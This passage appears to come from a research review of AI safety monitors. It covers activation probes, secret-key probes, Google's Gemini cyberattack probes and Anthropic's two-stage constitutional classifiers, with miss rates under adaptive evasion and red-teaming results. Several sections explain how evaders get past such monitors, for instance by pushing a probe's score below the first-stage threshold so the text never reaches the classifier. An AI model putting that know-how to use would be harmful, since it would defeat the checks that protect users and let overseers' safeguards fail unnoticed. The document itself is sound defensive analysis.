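|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, a text classifier | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, a text classifier | 88% | 79% |
| Dense probe | 75% | 93% |
| Secret-key monitor | 68% | 37% |

In the last column, the secret key cuts evasion by more than half. But an evader can instead use prompts that weren't aimed at any monitor, and the secret-key monitor missed 68% of the harmful responses to those. If we take each monitor's higher miss rate from the two columns, the secret-key monitor misses 68% and the others miss 88% to 93%. The secret key still helps, but much less than in the adaptive test alone. This comparison is approximate because the two columns may cover somewhat different sets of harmful responses.

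In a harder test, prompts had to evade four monitors with different keys before the researchers tried them on a fifth. Of 1,000 candidates, 16 (1.6%) got past all four, close to the 1.9% expected if each monitor independently missed 37%. Six of those 16 (37.5%) also got past the fifth monitor. This is about the same as the rate for prompts aimed at a single stand-in, so practising on several keys didn't seem to help. With only 16 prompts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

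With the watermark, the model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 82.3% to 80.1%, and its scores on six other benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. The evader in these tests couldn't query the operator's monitor. If users can tell when the monitor has flagged them, for example because the service blocks the answer, they could use that to search for prompts that escape it.

### Reading the response instead of the prompt

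*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed that the probe read activations during the first few tokens of the model's answer, because some misleading inputs may look harmless until the model begins to comply. The paper reported that on one Llama model such a probe caught 80% of one kind of harmful input, but only 65% when the evader took the probe into account. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so neither figure counts as evidence.

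Mitra's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on those experiments, concerns defences that intervene only when an activation at one layer falls outside a region they treat as harmless. Such a defence will miss any harmful input whose activation lies inside that region, however often it checks. This conclusion is nearly true by definition and applies to both sparse and dense probes. But the argument doesn't show how hard such inputs are to find, which is what matters for comparing monitors.

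### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main problem was that they had trained the probes on short prompts, but the probes had to work on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request may take up only a few lines. If a hundred harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 others score zero, the average score is only about 0.001.

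Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe that used the maximum caught every harmful long prompt but also flagged 44% of ordinary ones. For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence.

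The table shows error rates for some of the classifiers. "Reworded" prompts are harmful requests that a language model disguised. The answers to these prompts were checked to make sure they were still harmful.

| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Reworded prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
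| Attention probe | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Chosen probe, highest window | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Same design, highest single tokens | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The new designs did about as well when trained only on short prompts. They still needed varied training data, including innocent security questions that resembled attacks and conversations that gradually became harmful.

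Neither approach helped much against deliberate rewording. The chosen probe missed five times as many reworded prompts as plain ones. Changing only how the probe pooled its scores nearly halved these misses but caused somewhat more false alarms, and results for that version varied widely between training runs. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive evasion.

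They call the reworded prompts "adaptive red teaming", but the final set came from a single rewrite of each request. An earlier version that repeatedly revised prompts using feedback did not work significantly better. The test was therefore closer to a test of transferred attacks than to a fully adaptive one, and a determined evader might get more prompts through than these figures show.

Kramár and colleagues also paired a probe with a prompted language model. The probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although the error bars overlapped. At another setting, the pair did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, an evader who can push the probe's score below the lower threshold never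 faces the language model, so the pair is only as hard to evade as the probe is at that threshold.

The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini for ordinary users.

### Anthropic's two-stage monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used probes that need little compute to decide which prompts a larger classifier should read. This cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy. Some pairs of probe and classifier did slightly better than the larger classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors. They warn that this gain may disappear if the probe is easier to evade, and they ran no adaptive tests.

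A simple pipeline of this kind flags a text only if both stages flag it. If each stage independently misses 10% of harmful texts, the pipeline misses 19%, whereas flagging a text when either stage does would miss only 1%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because a false alarm there only leads to some extra computation.

Under the bell curves from the three-probe example, a probe that had to decide alone at a 0.05% false-positive rate would miss about 38% of harmful texts, and the average harmful text would have a margin of 0.3. A probe that could send 5.5% of harmless texts to a second stage would miss about 2%, and the average margin would be 2.0. An evader would have to lower a typical harmful text's score more than six times as far to keep it from the second stage as to get it past the lone probe.

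These percentages are close to those in Anthropic's production system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer while the model writes its answer, and a moving average smooths the scores so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model. For those exchanges, the final score is

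0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The probe determines which exchanges reach the classifier and also has more than half of the weight in the final score. Suppose the first threshold is −2 and the final one is 0. An exchange with a probe score of −1 and a classifier score of 2 gets a final score of 0.35, so the system flags it. If an evader lowers the probe score to −2.1, the exchange never reaches the classifier. The classifier therefore provides some protection against weaknesses in the probe, but only for exchanges with probe scores above the first threshold.

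Anthropic paid people to look for ways around four versions of its safeguards. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
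| Two text classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The production system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts isn't enough to show that the probe made the system harder to evade. At the rate for two text classifiers, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about half the time. It is safer to conclude that adding the probe let the system run on much less compute without an obvious loss of protection.

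Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because people can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teaming tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the probe itself is harder to fool. Other researchers have evaded dense probes with inputs optimised against them, which suggests the claim needs a separate test.

### Do any deployed monitors read only a few latents?

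No company has publicly described a deployed monitor that reads only a few latents. One may exist, since companies don't disclose every detail of their safeguards, but the best-documented systems are all dense. Google's probes pass the whole activation vector at one layer through a small neural network. Anthropic's probe assigns a weight to every coordinate of every layer, which would be about 188,000 weights for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer.

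Rakuten's detector of personal details comes closest to being an exception. Goodfire calls it the first known case of a business using SAEs for guardrails, but its classifier can use any latent in the dictionary.

These choices seem to be based more on accuracy and cost than on any finding that sparse probes are easier to evade. In Anthropic's tests, a probe that read all the layers missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges, and probes that read fewer layers always did worse. That is a reason to read more of the model's activations, but the exchanges weren't designed to evade any of these probes, and every probe read thousands of values.
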